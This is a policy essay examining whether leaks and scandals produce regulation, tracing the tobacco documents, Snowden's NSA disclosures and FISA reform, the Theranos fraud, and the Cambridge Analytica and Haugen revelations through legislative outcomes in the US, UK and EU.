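After Congress failed to pass a costlier deal, litigation made the tobacco companies promise the states more than $240 billion. It also restricted advertising in ways that legislators might have struggled to defend against free speech claims, and it created a public archive of about 70 million pages. Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues write in *Open doorway to truth* that few events have affected tobacco control as dramatically as the release of the documents.

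Rabin is more doubtful about the effect on smoking. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42.4 per cent in 1965 to just under 21 per cent in 2005, but it had already reached 24.7 per cent by 1997, the year of the first state settlements. He credits the decline mostly to health information, bans on smoking in public places, and taxes. He does not think the revelations directly led many people to quit, although he believes they made it politically easier to raise taxes.

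The lawsuits also depended on people who were already ill. If the clerk at the invented chemical plant leaked her memos before any explosion, a lawyer would struggle to find a client with losses to claim. After an explosion, the same memos would be strong evidence that the managers had known about the valve. Fear of creating such evidence might persuade the company to repair the valve, or it might persuade the managers to stop putting warnings in writing or to send them through lawyers, much as the tobacco companies had done with their research. The tobacco cases show that documents can help make companies liable for deaths that have already happened, and plaintiffs have since tried to use social media companies' internal papers in the same way. The cases give less reason to hope that documents can prevent a first death.

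No settlement gave any agency continuing power over what went into a cigarette. After the Supreme Court's decision, President Bill Clinton asked Congress to pass a law granting that power, but Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader and Scruggs's brother-in-law, saw no need for one. When Congress considered such a bill in 2007, the head of the FDA worried about the cost, and about asking an agency that approves medicines to oversee a product with no health benefit to outweigh its dangers.

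The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report and 15 years after Williams's papers became public. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, or about six million in those 15 years. The papers helped put FDA regulation on the agenda, but neither they nor the deaths led Congress to act quickly. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports in *U.S. Federal Court Cases* that it has since gone to court on behalf of health groups to make the FDA regulate the industry more aggressively.

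## Does the law close the gap that was revealed? Snowden and Theranos

Congress had hardly regulated cigarettes when Merrell Williams's papers appeared, but American law already covered the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 and the blood tests that former Theranos employees exposed in 2015. A special court supervised the surveillance, and federal inspectors visited the laboratories that ran the tests. The central claims of both exposés were true. The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, and Theranos's machines gave unreliable results. But Congress ended only one of the main surveillance programmes that Snowden revealed, and although Theranos's founder went to prison, the exemption that had let her sell the tests survived.

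### Two surveillance programmes

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order that required a division of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of every call on its systems, including local calls. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The call records listed the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

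The *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan federal agency, explains the procedure. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts that no other number in the chain shared, a single search would reach more than a million numbers.

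Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers the content of messages. The NSA selects foreigners outside the United States as targets and requires American companies to hand over the targets' emails and calls. The surveillance court approves the general procedures once a year but does not review each target. Collection under other parts of FISA needs individual court orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The Congressional Research Service reports that by 2011 the NSA was collecting 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, 91 per cent of them directly from internet companies through a system called PRISM. The NSA also collects messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can later search for them without a warrant.

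Earlier revelations had shaped both the court and Section 702. Congress passed FISA and created the court in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the agencies had spied on Americans for their political views. In 2005 the public learned that President George W. Bush had been bypassing the court since the September 11 attacks. Congress responded in 2007 and 2008 by making much of what he had been doing easier to do legally, partly through Section 702. Exposing a secret government practice can therefore lead to a law that permits it.

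### What the phone records were worth

The oversight board could not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

PCLOB also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. It reasoned that the whole country's phone records could not all be relevant to an investigation, and that the law allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. Two of the five members disagreed with this legal conclusion and opposed ending the programme. The board found no significant intentional misuse, so the scandal had no obvious villain. The government did charge Snowden, who has lived in Russia since 2013.

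Snowden's documents also helped challengers in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, and after the leak it could point to a court order covering its own calls. On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) that Congress had never authorised the phone-records programme. Judge Gerard Lynch called the government's argument about relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015).

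The court did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and it did not order the NSA to stop. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, and Congress was already debating what should replace it. Most campaigners, like the union official with the draft rule on valves, need a majority to change anything. The expiry date gave reformers an advantage because the programme's defenders needed a majority to keep it.

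### The USA Freedom Act

President Barack Obama signed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June 2015. It ended bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could still get them, but only if the court approved a particular number or similar search term, and only for that number's contacts and their contacts.

The act also changed the surveillance court, which had normally heard only from the government. Former judges had told the oversight board that they were comfortable with this for individual requests but wanted to hear opposing views on whole programmes. *AMICI CURIAE IN THE FISA COURTS* (2022) explains that, as a remedy, the court must now normally appoint outside advisers when a case involves a "novel or significant interpretation of the law".

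Under the replacement phone programme, companies kept sending the NSA records that contained errors. In 2018 the agency deleted everything it had received under the programme since 2015, and it shut the programme down early the next year. PCLOB put the cost at more than $100 million over three years. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

The law did close the gap that the first Snowden story revealed, without a disaster. The case is especially good evidence for the substitution view because Congress was withdrawing a power it had granted after a disaster. But the power was unusually easy to give up. The government's own overseers had found it nearly useless, and the NSA eventually abandoned the replacement on its own.

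### A state that defends its own powers

The USA Freedom Act left the main powers of Section 702 alone and did not restrict the NSA's spying abroad on the president's authority. One reason is that the evidence was different. In July 2014 the oversight board reported that Section 702 had produced valuable intelligence and was lawful at its core, though the board had doubts about some parts, including searches for Americans' messages.

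Congress renewed the section with minor changes in January 2018. HSToday, a homeland security publication, suggested this might be a sign that the reaction to Snowden was fading. During the next renewal, in April 2024, an amendment that would have required officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' communications failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

The 2024 law tightened some rules and loosened others. It permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and it required more training and supervision for FBI staff who search the data. But it also let the government collect intelligence on the international drug trade and compel help from almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. Before the next renewal, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for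 a warrant requirement, told Congress that the law now covered a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations (Goitein, 2026).

The number of targets has roughly quadrupled since the disclosures, from the government's estimate of 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025. But criticism of the FBI had some effect. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein warns that the FBI has not tracked all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

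A company that wants to avoid regulation has to persuade officials, but in surveillance the officials are the interested party and hold most of the evidence. A report by the House Intelligence Committee (2023) quotes Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen as saying that letting the authority expire would be a "grievous mistake". In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general warned Congress that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. They may be right, but most of the people who must judge the claim cannot see the files. Before the oversight board examined the telephone programme, officials had also defended it as important to counterterrorism.

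Under the casualties view, their warning works against reform. A member of Congress who votes for a warrant requirement risks being blamed for the next attack, while a person whose emails are searched unnecessarily usually never finds out.

Even so, Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), privacy-minded Republicans had blocked a simple renewal for months because they wanted a warrant requirement. The day before the deadline, 19 Republicans and all but seven House Democrats voted against a short extension. The lapse is hard to credit to Snowden. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) links the collapse in Democratic support to President Donald Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *A key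 intelligence law expires in April* says Americans probably last discussed these powers widely at the time of the Snowden disclosures.

The lapse did not stop the collection either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so it can continue until 17 March 2027. Unless Congress passes a new law, the government will then generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

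In November, supporters of Section 702 wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress met. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, explained the hurry in an interview by saying that after the new year "it's going to be a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta (2026), *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought tighter rules since before Snowden's leak, said he had never felt so close to real reform. If he succeeds, it will be due in large part to a scheduled expiry and the midterm elections.

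### Europe's data-protection law

Culpepper and Lee emphasise another result of the leak, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets rules for organisations that handle personal data. Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, had proposed it in January 2012, and technology companies had lobbied against it ever since. On 2 June 2013 Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was steering the bill through the European Parliament, complained to *Le Monde* that it had attracted more than 3,000 amendments. He said that 80 per cent of them came from outside the EU, mainly from Silicon Valley companies.

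The first Snowden stories appeared that week. Prospect describes how Reding then promoted her stalled bill as Europe's answer to the scandal. In March 2014 the Parliament backed it with only ten votes against. National governments agreed on their own version in June 2015, the EU adopted the final text in April 2016, and the rules took effect in May 2018.

The preparation view explains why there was a bill, which was almost eighteen months old when Snowden's documents came out, but it explains the outcome less well. In early June 2013 the amendments were weakening the bill or holding it up, and there is little sign that the companies were about to relent. The American food bill of 1906 had also been stuck among competing interests until the press made opposition embarrassing.

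But the GDPR does not cover national security, so it placed no new limits on the NSA or on European agencies such as Britain's GCHQ, whose own mass surveillance Snowden had also exposed. The closest it came was restricting companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign authorities. The European Commission had dropped a similar provision after American lobbying, before publishing its proposal. The Parliament restored it after the leak, and the final law kept a weaker version.

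Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner, had more success in court. He used Snowden's disclosures to challenge Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and in 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the agreement that permitted them. It struck down the replacement in 2020, partly because Section 702 gave Europeans too little protection. The rulings put pressure on the US government to offer Europeans new safeguards, but presidents did this by executive order, so Congress did not have to change Section 702.

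### How Theranos avoided review

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. By 2014, investors valued the company at about $9 billion, and it was testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens.

A company that sells a blood-testing machine or kit to other laboratories generally needs permission from the FDA. In practice, a laboratory that designed a test and ran it only on its own premises did not need permission. The FDA maintained that a 1976 law on medical devices gave it authority over these laboratory-developed tests, but for decades it mostly chose not to use that authority. The policy dated from a time when such tests were usually simple or rare, and hospital specialists ran them for their own patients.

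Theranos used the same exemption to sell tests to the general public. Staff in pharmacies drew blood and sent it to the company's laboratory. Because the machines stayed there, Theranos did not have to show the FDA that most of its tests worked before selling them.

Laboratories still needed a certificate from another agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Its inspectors check matters such as staff qualifications, record-keeping and quality control. They do not review each new test before patients can buy it, or require proof that doctors can learn anything useful about a disease from its result.

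### The employees and the newspaper

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz joined Theranos in 2013, soon after university. Cheung saw the company's machine, the Edison, repeatedly fail quality-control checks and colleagues discard inconvenient results as outliers. Shultz thought the company was evading the accuracy tests that regulators require of laboratories. In 2014 he wrote to New York State's health department under a false name, and an official replied that the practice he described would break the rules. He also complained to Holmes, whose deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent him a scathing reply. Both employees resigned that April.

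Shultz's grandfather George, a former secretary of state, sat on the company's board and at first believed Holmes rather than his grandson. Both former employees then helped John Carreyrou, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*. The company's lawyers threatened them, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence.

In his first article, published in October 2015, Carreyrou reported that at the end of 2014 Theranos had been using the Edison for only about 15 of its more than 200 tests. It ran most of the others on ordinary machines from companies such as Siemens, and some employees doubted the accuracy of the Edison's results. Holmes denied the story on television.

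Cheung had written to CMS in September, before the article came out, and inspectors visited the laboratory that month. They later found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In 2016 Theranos voided two years of Edison results, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. Cheung's complaint and Carreyrou's article both contributed to the company's collapse, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to public anger. CMS could act on a confidential complaint because it already had rules to enforce.

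### A conviction and a surviving exemption

Federal prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani in 2018. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the patient-fraud charges it decided. Another jury convicted Balwani on all counts, including those involving patients. Holmes was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison and Balwani to nearly 13.

The Theranos case suited a criminal trial because Holmes had told investors untrue things about her technology and customers, and a prosecutor could compare her statements with the company's records. Anyone who followed the trial could conclude that Holmes was the problem with Theranos, and that the problem ended when she went to prison.

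It is harder to show that the convictions prevented a stronger law. The FDA had proposed to start reviewing higher-risk laboratory tests in 2014, a year before Carreyrou's article. In November 2015, while Theranos was in the news, it published 20 case studies of other laboratories' tests that had harmed patients or could have. It shelved the proposal a year later, just after the presidential election. Prosecutors had not yet charged Holmes, so public satisfaction with the convictions cannot explain that decision.

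Laboratories had opposed the proposal from the beginning. Hospital and university laboratories feared that FDA review would be slow and expensive, and that they would have to drop tests for rare diseases or stop adapting tests to new research. Many pathologists regarded running these tests as part of practising medicine. These laboratories had little in common with Theranos, which helped them argue that its fraud was no reason to regulate them.

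Members of both parties then sponsored the VALID Act, first introduced in 2020. It would have created a single system for regulating test kits and laboratory-developed tests, with the strictest review for the riskiest tests. Makers of test kits broadly supported it, since they already had to satisfy the FDA while laboratories offering similar tests did not. A Senate committee included a version in a larger FDA bill in June 2022, but party leaders left it out of the final law in September and the year-end spending bill in December.

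The second omission came about a month after Holmes's sentencing. If the scandal had made opposition politically dangerous, as Culpepper and Lee's theory would suggest, the bill should have had a good chance then. But few voters had heard of the bill, and the laboratories that would have to comply were lobbying hard against it. This is the situation Stigler described, and it continued even though the scandal had already inspired a bestselling book and a television series.

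### Ten words in a regulation

The FDA then tried to act alone. In May 2024 it issued a rule that added ten words to its definition of a diagnostic product, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". It planned to phase in its requirements over four years. After laboratories objected, it said it would generally not require review of tests already on the market, or of some tests that hospitals developed for patients who had no alternative.

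Two associations representing laboratories and molecular pathologists sued in Texas. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan struck down the whole rule. He held that the device law covers physical products, not professional services such as laboratory-developed tests, and that Congress had assigned CMS to supervise laboratories. The FDA could still regulate the instruments and chemicals a laboratory used, but not the test as a whole.

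The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA removed the ten words. Before Theranos, the agency had claimed authority over these tests but seldom used it. Now a court had rejected the claim, so the agency's legal position was weaker than when Carreyrou published his first article. The tobacco case had ended similarly in 2000, when the Supreme Court told the FDA that it needed a new law from Congress.

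### Whether the old law was enough

Opponents of the FDA's rule can reasonably argue that existing oversight worked in the Theranos case. An employee reported her concerns in a letter, inspectors came, and the laboratory lost its certificate within a year. Fraud law dealt with the people who had lied. On this view, there was no gap to close, and imposing a rule on thousands of honest laboratories because of one dishonest company would have been a typical mistake of lawmaking after a scandal. The rule might also have delayed useful tests, a harm the press rarely reports.

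The inspection system had followed an earlier exposé. In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked laboratory staff were misreading the smears used to detect cervical cancer, and Congress strengthened the law on laboratories the following year. That exposé also involved casualties, since some women had died after laboratories missed their cancers.

However, the system reacted late. Theranos sold tests for about two years before Cheung wrote to CMS. Carreyrou later reported that an inspector who visited in 2013 never saw the room where the Edisons were running. Patients received wrong results, and one woman's test wrongly suggested that she was losing her pregnancy. Review before sale would at least have required evidence for each test, though Holmes might have tried to deceive the FDA as well.

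The counterargument is also much stronger for fraud than for error. A laboratory can follow every CMS procedure and tell its investors the truth, yet sell a test that does not predict the disease it is supposed to. Several of the FDA's 20 case studies concerned tests of this kind. Theranos drew attention to laboratory-developed tests, but its case was so clearly one of fraud that it was poor evidence of how often honest laboratories get them wrong.

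## Does a scandal need a bill already drafted? Cambridge Analytica and Facebook

The first Snowden stories appeared while the European Parliament was already working on a data-protection bill, and Europe ended up with a strong law. We can't tell from one case how much the draft mattered. Two later scandals at Facebook are a better test, because each reached several legislatures at once, and only some of them had already drafted a bill. If the preparation view is right, the same revelations should have led to laws mainly in those legislatures.

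### How a quiz collected 87 million profiles

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook as an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 300,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook also let an app collect data on its users' friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. Facebook later estimated that the app had reached up to 87 million profiles, or about 290 for every person who took the quiz.

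Kogan compared people's quiz answers with the pages they had "liked", and used the pattern to predict the personalities of friends who had not taken the quiz. His company sold the results to SCL, the British parent of Cambridge Analytica. SCL matched them by name, birth date and location with records it had bought on American voters, and built profiles of about 30 million people whom political advertisers could target.

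Facebook had announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, but it let existing apps keep that access for a year. Kogan asked to keep his longer for research. Facebook refused, but let his app run until the year was up.

The press reported the basic story in 2015 without causing a scandal. That December, *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015) reported in *Fortune* that a little-known data company was helping a Republican presidential candidate use voters' Facebook likes. Christopher Wylie, Cambridge Analytica's research director until late 2014, said in his *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2018) that Facebook learned of the harvesting in 2015 and did not warn the people affected. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Carole Cadwalladr, a British reporter, spent a year persuading him to speak publicly. In March 2018 she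 published his account jointly with *The New York Times* and British television.

Wylie told the senators that Facebook had threatened to sue *The Guardian* over the story. Fortune (2018) noted that Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica on the Friday before publication, apparently to get ahead of the news. Facebook also banned Wylie. The story now had an insider willing to be named and a much bigger political connection, since Cambridge Analytica had gone on to work for Donald Trump's winning campaign.

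### What the firm could really do

Wylie told the Senate that Cambridge Analytica looked for people's "mental and emotional vulnerabilities" and aimed messages at their fears and racial biases. The firm claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized the firm's equipment and reviewed 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, it judged that the marketing claim was probably exaggerated (ICO 2020). The firm mostly used standard methods that anyone could download for free. Its predictions were fairly accurate for the people whose data had trained the models but probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its own staff doubted them. The ICO could not establish whether any particular campaign had used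 Kogan's data. It found that the firm had played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about one party's membership data.

The ICO confirmed that the firm had taken the data but found little sign of the power over voters that had made the story frightening. Officials reached similar conclusions when they checked Sinclair's novel and Nader's chapter on the Corvair. The ICO's letter came in October 2020, more than two years after California had passed a law.

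### Fines and a privacy order

The largest penalty came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any government had imposed before. According to FTC (2019), the company had broken a 2012 order by misleading users about who could see their information. The agency alleged that Facebook kept giving some apps friends' data until at least June 2018, four years after promising to stop.

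The settlement also placed Facebook under a new 20-year order. The company has to review the privacy risks of every new product before launching it, and a committee of independent directors oversees the work. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and could face criminal penalties for a false certification. Some experts had expected the FTC to fine him personally or limit his authority, MPR News (2019) reported. It did neither, and Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two.

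The $5 billion Facebook paid was about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. The company also paid $100 million to settle charges that it had misled investors, and later agreed to pay users $725 million. The ICO fined it £500,000, the most Britain's old law allowed. Cambridge Analytica closed. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted limits on his future business in the United States and lost the right to run a British company for seven years.

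The FTC could act without a new law because Facebook was already under an order, much as inspectors could close the Theranos laboratory because it needed a certificate. But the order binds only Facebook, so another company could have let a quiz collect data about its users' friends without violating it.

Facebook changed its own rules faster than any government did. In *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, Schroepfer (2018) announced nine limits within three weeks of the first stories. Apps could no longer ask for users' religious or political views, for example, and needed approval before seeing their photos or posts. Facebook also stopped people from finding a profile by entering a phone number, after concluding that strangers had probably copied public information from most profiles that way.

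### California's deadline

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer in the San Francisco area, began researching a privacy law in January 2016. He doubted that legislators would stand up to the technology companies, so he turned to a California procedure that lets citizens put a proposed law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. He told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* (2019) that he submitted his first version in September 2017 and a revised one in October, five months before the scandal.

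Mactaggart's proposal would let people find out what a company had collected about them and forbid it to sell the information. It would also hold companies responsible for careless security. Facebook gave $200,000 to the campaign against it. On 11 April 2018, while Zuckerberg was testifying to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, the company said it would give no more, according to KQED. By May, Mactaggart had 629,000 signatures and needed only 366,000.

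Technology companies then asked the legislature to step in. According to The Intercept (2018), they feared a law that only another public vote could change, whereas legislators could amend an ordinary statute. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure if the legislature passed something close to it before the deadline for removing it from the ballot. On 21 June, according to the law firm BakerHostetler, legislators replaced the contents of an existing bill about internet providers with the compromise. A week later the Assembly passed it 73 to 0 and the Senate 36 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB375*, 2018). The governor signed it the same day, a few hours before the deadline.

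Business lobbyists openly disliked the law. CalChamber Alert's *Closer Look at Privacy Law* (2018) complained that the state had rushed it through to avoid an "even worse ballot initiative". That complaint is good evidence of why no legislator voted against the law. If they had rejected it, voters might have passed the initiative in November.

Nobody had died, and the harm to voters was doubtful, so California's law counts against the view that regulation requires casualties. It is less certain how much the scandal contributed to the law. Mactaggart was already collecting signatures when the story broke, and his measure might well have qualified for the ballot anyway. Culpepper told Grossmann that the scandal convinced legislators the measure would definitely pass. This is plausible, since the scandal also drove one of the measure's richest opponents out of the campaign. But it had little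 effect on the law's contents. The draft dealt mainly with companies that trade in personal data, and legislators did not rewrite it to focus on quizzes and friends' profiles.

The companies kept trying to weaken the law after it passed, so Mactaggart put a second measure on the ballot in 2020. It was more than 50 pages long and allowed later amendments only if they strengthened privacy. About 56 per cent of voters approved it. Culpepper says that the industry then turned to other states, and that Amazon wrote the much milder bill that Virginia passed.

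In Britain, too, Parliament was already considering a data-protection bill in March 2018, when the regulator, the ICO, had to wait several days for a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's office. The government amended the bill to let the ICO demand information more quickly and inspect some premises without warning, and it became law in May. Here the scandal did change the wording, because it revealed a weakness in the regulator's powers while the bill could still be amended.

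### Privacy in Congress

Congress had no comparable privacy bill ready. The Obama administration had drafted one after Snowden's leak, but its officials consulted the technology companies so thoroughly that, in Culpepper's account, neither the companies nor the privacy campaigners wanted the bill.

Congress did have a narrower bill. In October 2017, three senators, one of them a Republican, had introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have made platforms disclose who paid for political advertisements. Facebook endorsed it in April 2018, at the height of the scandal, but Congress still did not pass it. This is a serious problem for a simple version of the preparation view, because the bill was already drafted and relevant, and Facebook no longer opposed it.

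In 2022 a House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, partly because California's representatives objected that it would override their state's stronger law.

By June 2026, eight years had passed since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which had once made privacy rules hard to oppose. That month the House held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill to replace 22 state laws with one national standard. Critics said it would weaken protections in states such as California. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the committee, said, "We're competing with China to innovate", according to IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026).

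### What Haugen's documents showed

Frances Haugen worked at Facebook on the team that dealt with political misinformation. Before leaving in May 2021 she copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion, which she gave to *The Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The newspaper began publishing its findings in September, and she revealed her identity on television on 3 October.

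The documents covered many subjects, including violence abroad and special treatment for celebrities, but Congress focused mostly on the research on teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owned. One internal slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The slide overstated the finding. The researchers had asked girls who already felt bad about their bodies how Instagram affected them, and 32 per cent said it made them feel worse. If half of all girls felt bad about their bodies, that would be about one in six of all girls. Facebook replied that some of the studies involved only a few dozen teenagers, and that for 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

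Surveys like these cannot show what caused the girls' feelings. A girl may blame Instagram for unhappiness that began at school, or fail to notice how it affects her. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask some teenagers to stop using Instagram and compare them with others who kept using it. Like the tobacco papers, the documents were better evidence of what the company knew. Facebook's own staff thought the product was hurting some children while executives reassured the public.

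Haugen told a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021 that Facebook put profit before safety. She wanted senators to regulate the systems that decide what each user sees, rather than ban particular posts, and to make the company share its data with outside researchers. Senators of both parties praised her and promised to act.

### Two European drafts

The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, ten months before Haugen testified. The draft already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems created, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Its main provisions closely matched her advice, but she cannot have been their source. She spoke to a committee of the European Parliament in November 2021, while members were deciding on amendments. Negotiators agreed on a final text the following April.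 Platforms that break the law can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

Culpepper credits the earlier scandal. He told Grossmann that Margrethe Vestager pushed the act and a companion law on competition through "on the back of" Cambridge Analytica. The order of events is consistent with this, but the Commission's proposal came 33 months after the Cambridge Analytica stories, and Europe's existing rules for online services dated from 2000, so some revision was likely anyway. Haugen probably made it harder for the companies to weaken the draft, though nobody can say how much weaker it would otherwise have become.

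Britain's government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. A parliamentary committee was already examining it when Haugen testified there on 25 October, and the committee's report that December drew on her evidence. The bill became law two years later. Campaigners could also point to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. In 2022 a coroner found that such content had contributed to her death. Her father had campaigned for a law since 2019, before Haugen went public. The British act is therefore weak evidence that leaked documents can prompt regulation without a death.

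### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led Haugen's hearing, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design did not contribute to harms such as eating disorders in children. Drafting it took only four months, so not having it ready in October 2021 caused little delay. Congress also had an older bill. Two other senators had introduced it in May 2021 to extend existing limits on collecting children's data to teenagers.

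The Senate passed the two together in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not vote on them before that Congress ended. Technology companies lobbied against the safety bill, and some civil liberties groups feared that officials would use it to make platforms remove lawful material, such as advice for gay teenagers. House Republican leaders also worried about censorship. Rules about what children see online partly regulate speech, unlike rules on steering columns, so opponents had a respectable reason to reject the bill.

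Leading House members were still negotiating a children's internet safety bill in June 2026, when they announced a bipartisan agreement on it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported that the changes to the bill addressed Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws. On 1 September a House subcommittee took up a separate Republican bill that had begun as a ban on social media for children. Members replaced the ban with a requirement for parental consent, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

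### New whistleblowers and two juries

More insiders from Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, came forward in 2025. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a memoir in March and testified in April about the company's dealings with China. Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting the book. In August, a news agency exposed the company's rules for chatbots. In September, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told senators that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Meta denied the allegation.

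The researchers also said that the company reacted to Haugen's disclosure by involving lawyers more closely in sensitive research, and that the lawyers discouraged staff from collecting evidence that might look bad if it leaked. If this is right, her disclosure made later disclosures harder.

Lawsuits produced more documents, as they had against the tobacco companies. Court papers unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. The study came closer to measuring an effect than the Instagram surveys had. Meta had ended the project, and said the method was flawed.

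In early 2026, before Congress had settled on a rule for children's safety, two juries ruled against Meta after hearing evidence from its files. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their products and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. The plaintiffs had focused on design and on the company's own statements because American law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

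### Was it the draft?

The results in each place were as follows.

| Scandal | Jurisdiction | Bill ready when the story broke? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | California | Yes, a ballot measure | Privacy act in three months |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | United Kingdom | Yes, before Parliament | Data-protection act with added powers in two months |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | US Congress, privacy | No agreed bill | No general law; House hearing on a new bill in June 2026 |
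| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | US Congress, political advertisements | Yes | Bill not passed |
| Haugen, 2021 | European Union | Yes | Digital Services Act, 2022 |
| Haugen, 2021 | United Kingdom | Yes, in draft | Online Safety Act, 2023 |
| Haugen, 2021 | US Congress | Yes on teenagers' data; no on platform design | Senate passed both in 2024; House still negotiating a safety bill in June 2026 |

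Every new law in the table had a draft ready, as the preparation view predicts. But every failure was in Congress, where two of the stalled bills had also been ready. Congress passes few major laws of any kind. A bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 of the 100 senators, and a party leader can block it by declining to schedule a vote. A British government with a majority can expect to pass most of what it introduces, and the European Commission seldom proposes a major law without some confidence that governments want it. In Britain and the EU, a finished draft is therefore partly a sign that the people in power have already decided to legislate.

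Culpepper attributes the gap between Europe and the United States to "timing and institutions", and institutions seem to matter at least as much as timing. Facebook is also American, so European politicians could impose costs on it without threatening a large employer at home, and they had fewer campaign donations from its lobbyists to lose. Voters' existing distrust of technology companies could be another common cause, encouraging politicians both to start drafting a bill and later to vote for it.

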